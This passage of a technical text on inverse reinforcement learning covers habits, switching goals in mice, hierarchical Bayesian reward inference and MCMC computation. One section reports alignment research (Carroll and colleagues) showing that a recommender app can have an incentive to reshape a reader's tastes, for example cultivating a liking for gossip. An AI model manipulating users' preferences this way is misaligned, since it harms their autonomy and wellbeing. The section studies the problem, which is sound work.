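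An experiment gives better evidence. If the gym gives a free month to randomly chosen members, their tastes will on average match everyone else's, so any later difference in attendance must come from the free month, though it could arise through improved fitness as well as habit. Past price changes can serve the same purpose if they were unrelated to members' tastes.

A temporary change can also have lasting effects without altering anyone's choices. In another version of their model, Bierlaire and colleagues add part of last period's whole utility to this period's. If 80% carries over, a discount worth 1 last month adds 0.8 this month and 0.64 next month, even for a member who stayed at home. This could describe someone whose opinion of the gym improved when she saw the offer.

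### Records that start in the middle

To estimate a habit, the observer needs to know each person's previous choice, but the record doesn't show what came before the first one. The simplest solution is to take the first choice as given and start the likelihood from the second. This gives wrong estimates if the observer also assumes that tastes have the same distribution whatever the first choice was. Most members whose records begin with a visit are regulars, so an observer who assumes that only half of them are will infer a habit to explain why they keep coming.

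This is the *initial-conditions problem*, and it can distort other estimates too. Bierlaire and colleagues describe two commuters with strong habits, one who loves driving and one who loves public transport. Both stick to their usual way of travelling even when it is slower or more expensive. If the records begin after these habits have formed, the commuters may seem to prefer slow or expensive journeys, so the estimated effects of time and price will be wrong.

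Heckman's remedy was to add a separate equation for the first recorded choice, in which the hidden taste is one of the causes. The first choice then counts as evidence about the taste. In 2005, Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed a simpler method, which Bierlaire and colleagues adopt. It lets the distribution of tastes depend on the first recorded choice y_i0 and on personal characteristics x_i:

$$\alpha_i=a\,y_{i0}+b\cdot x_i+\zeta_i$$

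where ζ_i is a normally distributed remainder. The observer estimates a and b together with everything else. The method is easy to use because it only adds variables to the model. But a depends on when the records happened to begin, so it isn't a fact about people's preferences, and the formula is of little use for predicting the behaviour of someone with no recorded first choice.

Analysts can also estimate a separate α_i for every person, without assuming anything about how tastes are distributed. Bierlaire and colleagues recommend this only for very long records. Over twelve months, about 28% of the gym's regulars would go every time, and the value of α_i that best fits such a record is infinite.

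Records that start when a process begins aren't missing any past choices. Even so, the men in Keane and Wolpin's study of careers already differed at 16, when their records began.

### Why persistent shocks break the softmax

The softmax formula depends on taste shocks being independent over time. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2023) replaces the Gumbel distribution with a flexible mixture of Gumbel distributions, because the standard model can give misleading forecasts when the shocks aren't Gumbel-distributed. It still assumes that each period's shocks are independent of the last. If they aren't, the person plans differently, and the observer has to infer rewards differently.

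A lifetime gym membership shows the effect on planning. Suppose it is worth 0.5 a month on average, or 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, but this month the member feels so disinclined to exercise that its value is 2 lower. If the feeling will be gone next month, the membership is still worth 5 − 2 = 3 and she buys it. If 90% of the feeling carries over each month, it costs her 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5 in total, and she doesn't buy. Her present taste is therefore part of the state she plans from:

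$$Q(s,\omega,a)=r(s,a)+\omega(a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\;E\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',\omega',a')\,\Big|\,\omega\Big]$$

If the observer knew ω, her choice probability would still be a softmax of Q. He doesn't know it, and her past choices now carry information about it. He has to consider every path that her taste could have taken and weight each by its probability:

$$L_i=\int p(\omega_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1,\omega_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(\omega_t\mid\omega_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\omega_t)\;d\omega_1\cdots d\omega_T$$

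With twelve months and ten possible levels of taste, there are 10¹² possible paths of taste. The observer can avoid listing them by updating his beliefs one month at a time. In the gym example with drifting tastes, he starts by giving a member a 50% chance of being in a keen phase. A visit raises this to 95%, but by the next month it falls to 86% because her phase may have changed. A second visit raises it to 99%, and it falls to 89% by the following month. He then predicts that she will go with probability 85%, the figure in the table.

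When taste varies continuously, a computer can approximate these beliefs with particle filtering, which Bierlaire and colleagues recommend. The computer simulates many tastes, moves each one forward by a month, and then gives more weight to those that make the observed choice likely. The planning problem still has an extra state variable, and the computer must solve it again for every guess at the parameters.

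In 2012, Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum worked out when records can identify a model in which a hidden taste changes over time. They assumed that the taste, the choices and the recorded states together form a Markov process. Five consecutive periods of data per person are then enough to determine how choices depend on the taste and how the taste changes. Four are enough if the process's rules stay the same over time. Under different assumptions, Kasahara and Shimotsu needed six periods to identify fixed types when past choices matter.

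The idea resembles using eigenvalues to separate two types. Once the observer holds the neighbouring months' records fixed, earlier and later behaviour are related only through the taste in between. This requires that last month's taste affect this month's record only through this month's taste and last month's record. Different levels of taste must also lead to different behaviour, and the observer needs a way to label the levels, such as assuming that keener members go more often.

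As with fixed types, the recorded variables must take enough different values. If a taste has five levels, the observer needs a more detailed record than whether the person went or skipped, such as the number of visits each month. The result gives only choice probabilities, so the observer still needs a discount factor and an anchor to infer rewards.

### Goals that switch

In IRL, most research on changing tastes has used animals, which often change goals within minutes. One set of experiments recorded two groups of ten mice for seven hours as they moved freely in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One group was thirsty and had a water port in the labyrinth, while the other had free access to water beforehand and no port.

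Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the mice's tastes as drifting. The reward for each place is a weighted sum of a few maps, such as one that rewards the water port and another that rewards the entrance, or home. The weights change a little every second, like ω with ρ equal to 1. In thirsty mice, the water port had a higher reward than home for about the first six seconds, and a lower one after that.

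But that analysis gives all the journeys the same weights, so the result describes an average mouse. If some mice abruptly lost interest in water after four seconds and others after eight, the average would still decline gradually. The method also needs over a hundred journeys, and the researchers first selected 200 similar ones.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume abrupt changes instead. Their mouse has a small number of reward functions, or intentions, and a hidden Markov chain determines which one is active. If Λ_jk is the probability of switching from intention j to intention k, the likelihood of a journey is

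$$L=\sum_{z_1,\ldots,z_T}\Pi_{z_1}\pi_{z_1}(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where z_t is the intention at step t and Π gives the starting probabilities. If the mouse could never switch, this would reduce to the finite mixture for hidden types. The fitting method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, is the EM algorithm again, except that it calculates the probability of each intention at every step, using both earlier and later moves.

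For the thirsty mice, the Bayesian information criterion favoured two intentions, which the researchers named "thirsty" and "tired". These mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back. The mice that weren't thirsty alternated between exploring and heading home. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted held-out journeys better than the drifting model, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that goals change in steps. Some of the advantage may have another cause, because in their simulations the method also did better when both models had only one reward.

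They also studied nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded spout changed once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. With three intentions, the results were:

| Inferred intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a success, switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after a success, chooses at random after an error | 64% |
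| Exploration | Switches whatever happened | 56% |
| All trials | | 74% |

The gap in accuracy is weak evidence that the intentions are real. Staying after a success and switching after an error is the best strategy in this task, so trials that fit it will tend to be correct whatever the mouse intended. The number of intentions was also partly a matter of judgement, since two fitted about as well as three.

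The reward for each intention comes from a Bellman equation that contains only that intention. A thirsty mouse in this model therefore plans as if it will always be thirsty, even though the observer estimates that it will soon be tired. A forward-looking person in an economic model would allow for the change. The simplification may do little harm for a mouse in a labyrinth, but someone who buys a year's gym membership while keen on exercise needs to consider how long the keenness will last.

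In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of dependence on the past. The chance of switching intentions depends on where a mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. They fitted the model, SWIRL, to 238 recordings of thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, and found three intentions: seeking water, going home and exploring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the water-seeking reward was 1.0 for arriving at the water port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving.

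This pattern makes sense, because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. How long ago the mouse last drank matters to it, but the recorded state leaves that out. The mouse's previous position partly stands in for the missing information, so the pattern isn't a habit. The choices alone also don't determine the three numbers. A shaping term that made the port more valuable would raise the reward for arriving and lower the reward for leaving without changing the mouse's behaviour.

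In a second data set, the model predicted sequences of behaviours, such as sniffing and grooming, in mice wandering around an empty arena. Letting the reward depend on the past made these predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had merged consecutive repeats of a behaviour, which made the time between steps uneven. Merging also removes much of the persistence that such a model is meant to explain. For two of the five intentions, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with the animals' dopamine levels, which is modest support from evidence other than the animals' choices.

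A longer memory makes the state space grow quickly, since remembering two positions in the labyrinth requires 127² = 16,129 states. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) instead infers a reward machine, a small set of internal states that track relevant past events. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which condenses the whole history into a list of numbers and computes the probability of each intention from them.

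Their model, PRISM, had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out labyrinth data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual move. The comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because the network's input at each step includes the move made at that step. If the scores use the resulting probabilities, each prediction is based partly on the move being predicted.

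Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, it divided the recordings into segments of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The fit kept improving up to six intentions, the most they tried, but with more than four the segments became too short to interpret. As with hidden types, a better fit didn't show how many goals the operators had.

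### Preferences that others can change

Switching models assume that the set of possible rewards is fixed and that nobody else decides which one is active. Both assumptions fail when what someone shows a person changes her tastes. Suppose a reader values a day of essays at 2 and a day of gossip at 1, but would value gossip at 4 after an app showed her nothing else for thirty days. The table shows the total value she gets over 360 days under each policy.

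| What the app shows | By her original tastes | By her tastes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 720 | 720 |
| Gossip | 360 | 1,350 |

If a person's tastes change between January and March, her choices in the two months reflect different rewards, so an observer has no single reward to recover. If he pools the months, he gets a compromise that she never held. Even if he estimated both sets of tastes perfectly, he still might not know which policy is better for her.

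In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They made the person's reward function part of the state, so a machine's actions can change it. They showed that a system designed as if preferences were fixed can have an incentive to influence those preferences. For example, an app that maximises the reader's satisfaction, judged by her tastes at the time, will choose gossip.

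Planning less far ahead can weaken this incentive. An app that considers only today will show essays, because 2 is more than 1, but it may still change her tastes by accident. Judging everything by her original tastes removes the incentive in this example, but it would also hold her to tastes she might be glad to outgrow, such as a dislike of exercise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system, and each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be very useful.

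In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that apparent changes in taste usually reflect stable preferences combined with accumulated experience. On this view, the reader has a single reward function r(s,a) rather than two, and the value of gossip in it depends on how much of it she has already read. This model can predict her choices well if the observer records enough of her past.

The single reward doesn't settle which policy is better for her. Under it, gossip is worth 1,350 and essays 720, so a reader with perfect foresight who cared equally about every day would start on gossip at once. If she sticks to essays, she may not foresee how her tastes would change, or she may foresee it and not want to become someone who enjoys gossip. Her choices are the same in both cases, but only in the first would she have reason to be glad if the app changed her mind.

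Later in 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two co-authors argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They proposed that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards could forbid an app to cultivate a taste for gossip even if its readers would later enjoy the gossip. The people negotiating them would still bring their present tastes, including any that an app had already changed.

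## A posterior over a population of rewards

Most of the estimators for types, habits and drifting tastes return one best-fitting value for each unknown. When records are short, many other values fit almost as well, and forecasts can depend on which one the observer picks. A posterior keeps all these values, and with data on many people it can also describe how rewards vary across the population.

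### One person's reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert with reward R chooses action a in state s with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s,a;R)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s,b;R)\big)}$$

Q* comes from the ordinary Bellman equation, and α measures the observer's confidence that the expert picks good actions. She chooses at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the best action when α is large. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so a program samples from it by moving randomly among possible rewards, visiting the more probable ones more often.

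The prior can express general knowledge about the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows only the range of the rewards. A prior concentrated near zero suits problems where most states don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range suits problems with a few valuable goals. To avoid overfitting, their model restricts the reward to depend only on the state. This is a strong assumption, because it would rule out a gym member who simply likes going.

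One experiment used artificial adventure games where a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Situations that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have similar rewards. A prior that included this tendency recovered the rewards significantly better than a uniform or a normal prior did.

An observer who uses a non-Bayesian IRL algorithm has often chosen a prior, perhaps without knowing it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that most other non-Bayesian IRL algorithms also amount to finding the most probable reward, each with its own prior and likelihood.

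The most probable reward can be a poor summary of the posterior, which often has several separate peaks. An observer who wants to minimize the expected squared error in the reward should report the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir show that the mean is also enough to find the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior, because that policy is optimal for the mean reward.

For example, suppose an app books gym visits for a member who has started cycling to work. It assigns a 50% chance to her being the investor, for whom a visit is now worth −1.5, and 50% to her being the enthusiast, for whom it is worth 3. The mean is 0.75, so the app should book. But if it asked her first, it would book only for the enthusiast, and the average gain would be 1.5 a month. Asking is therefore worth 0.75 a month. An app that kept only one estimate of her reward would calculate no gain from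 asking.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert. One had not finished learning the task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. It succeeded even though its prior was uniform and the true rewards came from a normal distribution. Each problem had only one expert with one reward.

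### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Ramachandran and Amir's expert doesn't plan for her own errors, whereas the person in a DDC model plans for her later taste shocks. The first model's likelihood therefore uses the ordinary Q and the second's uses the soft Q, so they can give different rewards for the same choices.

Suppose a member is choosing between two passes for next month. One covers only swimming, and the other lets her choose between swimming and yoga on the day. Both activities are worth 0, and the passes cost the same. Under the ordinary Q with α = 1, the passes are equally good, so she picks the flexible one 50% of the time. Under the soft Q, being able to choose on the day is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, or 0.62 after discounting at 0.9, so she picks the flexible pass 65% of the time.

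An observer who sees her choose the flexible pass 65% of the time and uses the ordinary Q must conclude that she gets a reward of 0.62 from the pass itself. If the gym then cancels yoga, he will still predict 65%, whereas the soft model predicts 50%. The soft model is right only if her choices vary for reasons the observer can't see, such as yoga suiting her better on some days, and not through carelessness.

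The difference disappears when every action leads to states where the choice among later options is worth the same. This is true in the original gym example, where the advantage of going is 3 whether or not the member is fit. The difference is also small if one later option is always much better than the rest. With an advantage of 3, the log-sum exceeds the maximum by only 0.05. So the observer should worry most about actions that open up or close off later choices, such as education, savings and long contracts.

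Bayes' rule does not require the ordinary Q. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a different model of the expert only changes the likelihood. But Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still use the softmax of the ordinary Q in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call it the standard model.

### Three levels

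A hierarchical model extends this to many people. At the top is the population distribution, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each person's parameter θ_i comes from that distribution, and her choices come from the policy that θ_i implies. The observer knows neither μ nor τ, so they need a prior too. The posterior is

$$p(\mu,\tau,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\mu,\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(\theta_i\mid\mu,\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\pi_{\theta_i}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})\Big]$$

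If τ is 0, everyone has the same reward, which is the single-utility model. If τ is very large, the population distribution gives almost no information about any one person, so the observer in effect studies each person separately. Intermediate values give *partial pooling*, in which the estimate of each person's reward is a compromise between her own record and everyone else's.

The smallest example has two options, A and B. The utility of B is 0, the utility of A is u, and a person picks A three times out of three. The likelihood of her record is

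$$\Big(\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}\Big)^{3}$$

This rises with u forever, so maximum likelihood sends u to infinity and predicts that she will never pick B. Three choices cannot support that. Now suppose the population has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The observer maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, which apart from a constant is −u²/8. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$3\Big(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}\Big)=\frac{u}{4}$$

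The solution is u ≈ 1.76, for which she picks A with probability 0.85. The left-hand side is the pull of her record towards higher values of u, and the right-hand side is the pull of the population back towards 0. The posterior is wide, with a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Averaging over it gives a probability of 0.83 that she picks A next.

The population distribution pulls the estimate of a person's reward toward the values most people have. Suppose A is going to the gym, and most members are keen, with rewards for A that have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If a member skips three months in a row, the posterior mode for her reward is 0.29, and the observer still gives her a 57% chance of going next month. In the population with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the same record gives 15%. If she has lost interest, the 57% forecast is much too high for her, although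 such forecasts will be right on average if the population distribution is correct.

Pooling members' choices doesn't help separate investors from enthusiasts, however many members the gym has, so the prior alone determines the estimated split between them.

### Experts with related goals

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) brought hierarchical models to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. Their data are demonstrations of several tasks, which could come from one expert with changing goals or from several experts with different preferences. Each demonstration has its own reward and value of α, both drawn from population distributions that the program infers.

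They require the rewards in each task to be positive and add up to 1. Choices alone can't show whether one expert chooses more consistently than another because of a higher α or larger rewards. The constraint fixes the scale of the rewards, so in the model, greater consistency means a higher α.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify", and they offer a second model that doesn't require the observer to assume that mistakes follow any particular formula. The observer works out which policies could have produced the demonstration, then states how far from optimal he expects such a policy to be. Suppose a member always goes to the gym. Under a reward that makes each visit 0.5 worse for her than not going, her policy falls short of the best one by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the observer expects an average shortfall of 1 and gives larger shortfalls exponentially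 lower probability, a shortfall above 5 has only a 0.7% chance, so that reward gets little weight.

Their first experiments used a simple chain of states. With ten total demonstrations, the hierarchical model's advantage over plain imitation grew as the number of different tasks rose from one to ten. With longer demonstrations of a single task, the second model found good policies much more efficiently than a simple sampler for the first.

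A further experiment compared the hierarchical model with one that assumes a common reward. The researchers generated random problems and gave the models one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, the common-reward model's policies outperformed the error-prone demonstrator, but the hierarchical model did clearly better. Its lead grew as they added tasks, while the common-reward model slowly got worse because each new demonstration came from someone with a different goal.

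The size of the advantage may not carry over to real people. The researchers simulated all the demonstrators and drew their rewards from a hierarchical population of the same general form as the one the model assumes. An observer of real people has to guess that form.

### When the number of types is unknown

A finite mixture is also a hierarchical model, one whose population is a few points instead of a bell curve. A *Dirichlet process* is a prior over populations that allows any number of points.

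Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with the usual story of a Chinese restaurant with unlimited tables. The first customer sits at the first table. When customer i arrives, i − 1 people are already seated, and she chooses according to

$$P(\text{a table with } c \text{ people})=\frac{c}{i-1+\eta},\qquad P(\text{a new table})=\frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}$$

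Each table is a type, and everyone at it shares a reward, which is drawn from a prior when the first person sits there. People are more likely to join larger tables, so a few types tend to be common and others rare. A larger η makes new types more likely. With η = 1, the expected number of types is about 5 among 100 people and 7.5 among 1,000. With η = 5, it is about 16 among 100.

The data then change these probabilities. Suppose a gym already has 60 regulars, who go in 90% of months, and 40 occasional visitors, who go in 10%. A new member goes in six months out of twelve. Under either type, that record has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁶, or about 5 in 10 million. If all attendance rates are equally likely for a new type, the record's average probability is about 8 in 100,000. With η = 1, the existing types together have 100 times the prior weight of a new one, but the record is about 157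 times as likely under a new type. She therefore has a 61% probability of belonging to a new type.

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined this prior with Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. They compared their method with the Babeş-Vroman group's expectation-maximisation method and with running Bayesian IRL separately on each journey. In one test, three simulated drivers with different rewards drove on a three-lane motorway. The table shows how much value, measured by her true reward, a driver would lose by following the policy that is best for her inferred reward.

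| Method | Loss, observed journeys | Types found | Loss, new journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each journey separately | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Expectation-maximisation, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

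Expectation-maximisation did worst when the researchers gave it the correct number of types. It found only 2.2 types on average, so it must often have merged drivers with different rewards. Choi and Kim attribute the large variation in its results on another test to solutions that are only locally best, so better starting guesses might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with separate inference is more informative about pooling, and it shows a moderate improvement.

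The other test used a small grid, again with three reward functions, and varied the number of journeys per person. With few journeys, neither method had enough data to sort them reliably, and both did about as well as treating every journey separately. Grouping helped only as the number of journeys grew.

The Dirichlet process also allows for people with new rewards. Given a new journey, Choi and Kim's program assigns some probability to each known reward and some to a reward that nobody in the data had. A mixture with a fixed number of types can only assign the journey to its existing types.

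Michini and How use the same prior to group individual decisions rather than people. Each group has a *subgoal*, a single place or kind of place with a positive reward. In one simulation, a traveller visited several places on a grid and returned to the start. Three methods that assume one reward failed to reproduce the trip, because no single reward for places can lead someone both to leave a place and to come back to it. Michini and How's method found all four subgoals.

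But the grouping ignores the order of the decisions. Shuffling the record would give the same subgoals, so the method doesn't model a goal that persists for a while and then changes. With gym data, it could assign one woman's January and February visits to different goals as easily as it could the visits of two strangers. It therefore can't measure how much people differ from one another.

### How far the prior decides the answer

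The table shows how much the prior matters for the person who chose A three times. It gives the posterior mode of u and the implied probability of choosing A for populations with mean 0 and three different standard deviations.

| Population standard deviation | A three times out of three | A thirty times out of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 (71%) | 2.43 (92%) |
| 2 | 1.76 (85%) | 3.50 (97%) |
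| 5 | 3.13 (96%) | 5.00 (99%) |

After thirty choices, different priors give nearly the same predicted probabilities, but their estimates of u still differ by a factor of two. The prior therefore matters for longer when estimating how large a discount would make her switch than when forecasting her next choice.

In a hierarchical model, the observer doesn't have to pick the standard deviation τ, because other people's records provide evidence about it. But he does have to pick a prior for τ, and the records may be less informative than they seem. Suppose each member's record covers only one month, and the observer knows that the population's mean is 0. Every value of τ then predicts that half the members go. Even with a million members, the posterior for τ equals the prior, and an observer who saw only the posterior could think it was learned from the records.

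The shape of the population distribution is harder to get right than its width. In the gym where half the members are regulars and half are occasional visitors, an observer might assume a normal population. With three months of records for each member, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. It perfectly reproduces the number of members who go zero, one, two and three times.

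| | Two types (true) | Normal population |
|---|---|---|
| Members who go in 25 to 75% of months | 0% | 21% |
| Members who go in over 99% or under 1% of months | 0% | 26% |
| Chance of going next month after three visits in three months | 90% | 92% |
| Chance of going next month after two visits in three months | 82% | 65% |

A member who went twice is probably a regular who missed a month. The normal model pulls its estimate for her towards the middle, where this gym has nobody. Recruiting more members would make the observer more certain of the 4.1 but wouldn't change the shape of the fitted distribution. A fourth month of data would reveal the problem, because the normal model predicts that 9.5% of members will go exactly twice and the true figure is 4.9%. The observer could then switch to a mixture of several normal distributions or a Dirichlet process. It is worth comparing the model's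 predictions with such counts even when the individual forecasts look good.

Mixtures also have a problem called *label switching*. Calling the regulars type 1 and the occasional visitors type 2 fits exactly as well as the reverse, so the posterior has a peak for each naming. If a sampler spends equal time at both peaks, the average attendance rate of type 1 is 50%, which describes neither group, so Ramachandran and Amir's advice to report the posterior mean fails. Michini and How note that a sampler need only settle on one of the equivalent peaks. The observer can also report quantities that don't depend on the names, such as the probability that two given members belong to the same type.

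### What maximum likelihood can do as well

Maximum likelihood doesn't require the observer to treat each person separately. He can use it to estimate μ and τ, or the types and their shares, and then apply Bayes' rule to each person. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call this approach *empirical Bayes*. If the estimated mean and standard deviation were 0 and 2, it would also give the mode of 1.76 for the person with three choices of A. The fully Bayesian method is therefore not the only one that shrinks extreme estimates towards the population.

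The fully Bayesian method adds uncertainty about the population. Suppose the observer knows that the population's mean is 0 but has only five members, who go 2, 2, 1, 1 and 3 times over three months. These records vary no more than coin tosses would, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ is 0. Empirical Bayes then treats the members as identical and gives each a 50% chance of going next month, including the one who went every month.

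But five short records are too little evidence to rule out differences between people. If the observer starts by giving equal probabilities to τ = 0, 1 and 2, the records change them to about 50%, 35% and 15%. Averaging over these, he gives the member who went every month a 62% chance of going again. The exact figure depends on the three values he considered.

With 1,000 members and several months of data each, the estimate of τ would be precise and the two methods would give nearly the same results. An analyst who uses maximum likelihood can also roughly gauge the uncertainty by refitting to random resamples of the members. The Bayesian version is therefore most useful when there are few people or some types are rare, which is also when the prior on the population matters most.

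Estimating this posterior also takes a lot of computation. A finite mixture with three types needs three planning calculations for each guess at the rewards, however many people there are. If everyone has their own reward, each guess needs one calculation per person. A simple sampler that takes 10,000 steps for 1,000 people would have to solve ten million planning problems.

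## Computing the posterior when every guess requires planning

The personal computer that Rust used in the 1980s took about a minute to solve one planning problem. Running 10,000 steps for 1,000 people requires ten million solutions, which would have taken that computer 19 years. Running 20,000 steps would have taken 38 years.

The usual sampler is the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*. From the current guess θ, it proposes a new guess θ*, often by adding a small random number. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it moves to θ* with probability

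$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(D\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)}{P(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is and counts θ again. Take the person who picked A three times out of three, in the population with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the sampler is at u = 1.76 and proposes u = 3, the likelihood rises from 0.62 to 0.86, but the prior density falls by slightly more than half. The ratio is 0.67, so the sampler moves with probability 67%. In the long run, the share of its steps in any region equals the posterior probability of that region. This person had no future to plan for, so her likelihood took one line to calculate. For a forward-looking person, the same line requires a solved planning problem.

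### Solving the equation and sampling at the same time

Most of those millions of solutions would be nearly identical, because the sampler keeps returning to the same region and V changes smoothly with the reward. Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, take advantage of this. They apply the Bellman equation only once per guess and reuse the values from earlier guesses. Ching, Imai and colleagues (2012), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, give the steps for Gumbel shocks:

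1. Propose a new guess θ* near the current θ.
2. Estimate V in every state under θ* from the values V_l stored with recent guesses θ_l, giving closer guesses more weight:

$$\hat V(s;\theta^*)=\sum_l w_l\,V_l(s),\qquad w_l=\frac{K_h(\theta^*-\theta_l)}{\sum_k K_h(\theta^*-\theta_k)}$$

   where K_h is a bell curve of width h.

3. Use this estimate as the value of next period's states to get Q, and use the softmax of Q to get the likelihood. Do the same for the current θ, because the stored values have changed since the last round.
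4. Accept or reject θ* by the usual rule.
5. Calculate log Σ exp Q(s,a) in every state, which is one round of the soft Bellman equation, and store the results with θ*.

The last step stores the results even if the sampler rejected θ*. Samplers typically accept about a third of their proposals, so a list of accepted guesses would contain many repeats, while the proposals are all different and cover the surrounding region better. When the shocks have no convenient formula, the algorithm draws them at random and stores the value of the best option for those shocks. Averaging over the stored values therefore averages over the shocks too.

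Suppose a gym member faces the same choice every month between going and skipping, both worth 0, and β is 0.9. Her true V is 0.69/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.93. Starting from a stored value of zero, one round of the equation gives 0.69 and the next gives 1.32. The error falls below 1% after 44 rounds. An ordinary sampler runs all 44 before accepting or rejecting the guess. The new algorithm runs one per guess, so it needs at least 44 guesses in the same neighbourhood to become that accurate. Until then, it accepts and rejects guesses with the wrong probabilities. In their tests, Imai and colleagues discarded the first half of each run.

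Using neighbouring guesses adds another error. If going is worth 0.1, V is 7.44, and if going is worth −0.1, V is 6.44. Either value alone would be wrong by about 0.5, but their average of 6.94 is nearly right. The errors cancel only if the neighbours lie on all sides of the current guess. Ching and colleagues therefore expect the shortcut to work better with random sampling than with maximum likelihood, where the search usually follows a path towards the peak, so its earlier guesses lie on one side.

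### What the convergence proof requires

Imai and colleagues prove that the draws converge to draws from the true posterior, whatever the starting values. Each step of the algorithm depends on the stored values as well as the current guess, so the standard theorems about samplers, which assume that it depends only on the current guess, don't apply. The proof shows that the errors in the stored values disappear. Each round of the equation multiplies the old error by at most β, and the sampler gradually discards the oldest values. The noise from random shocks averages out as the number of stored guesses grows, and the error from using neighbours shrinks as the observer reduces h.

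For this to work, the parameters must lie in a closed, bounded region, and the sampler must be able to propose any point in it, so that it keeps returning to every neighbourhood. Rewards must be bounded, and both rewards and transition probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters. The proof also treats the discount factor as known.

The most demanding condition is that N·h^(9J) must grow without limit as h shrinks to zero, where N is the number of stored guesses and J is the number of parameters. Halving h without lowering N·h^(9J) takes 512 times as many stored guesses with one parameter and 262,144 times as many with two. The published tests instead keep h fixed and use between 1,000 and 3,000 stored guesses. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but the accuracy of an actual run is best checked against known solutions.

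### Tests with firms and shoppers

When people differ, each round of the algorithm has three steps. The sampler draws everyone's individual parameters given the population distribution, then the population's mean and spread given those individual parameters, and finally any parameters that everyone shares. The second step needs no planning, because the population's mean and spread affect a person's choices only through her own parameters.

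Imai and colleagues tested this on simulated firms that decide each period whether to be in a market. The 100 firms differed in how much they earned per unit of capital, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each had a record of 100 periods. Over 50 simulated data sets, the estimated mean and standard deviation averaged 0.2013 and 0.1006. A run of 10,000 rounds took 4 hours, compared with 31 hours for a sampler that solved the model fully at every guess. Maximum likelihood took 21 hours and was less accurate, putting the mean at 0.17, because it used too few random values (100 per firm) to represent the population. Using 1,000 values would have taken at least 200 hours.

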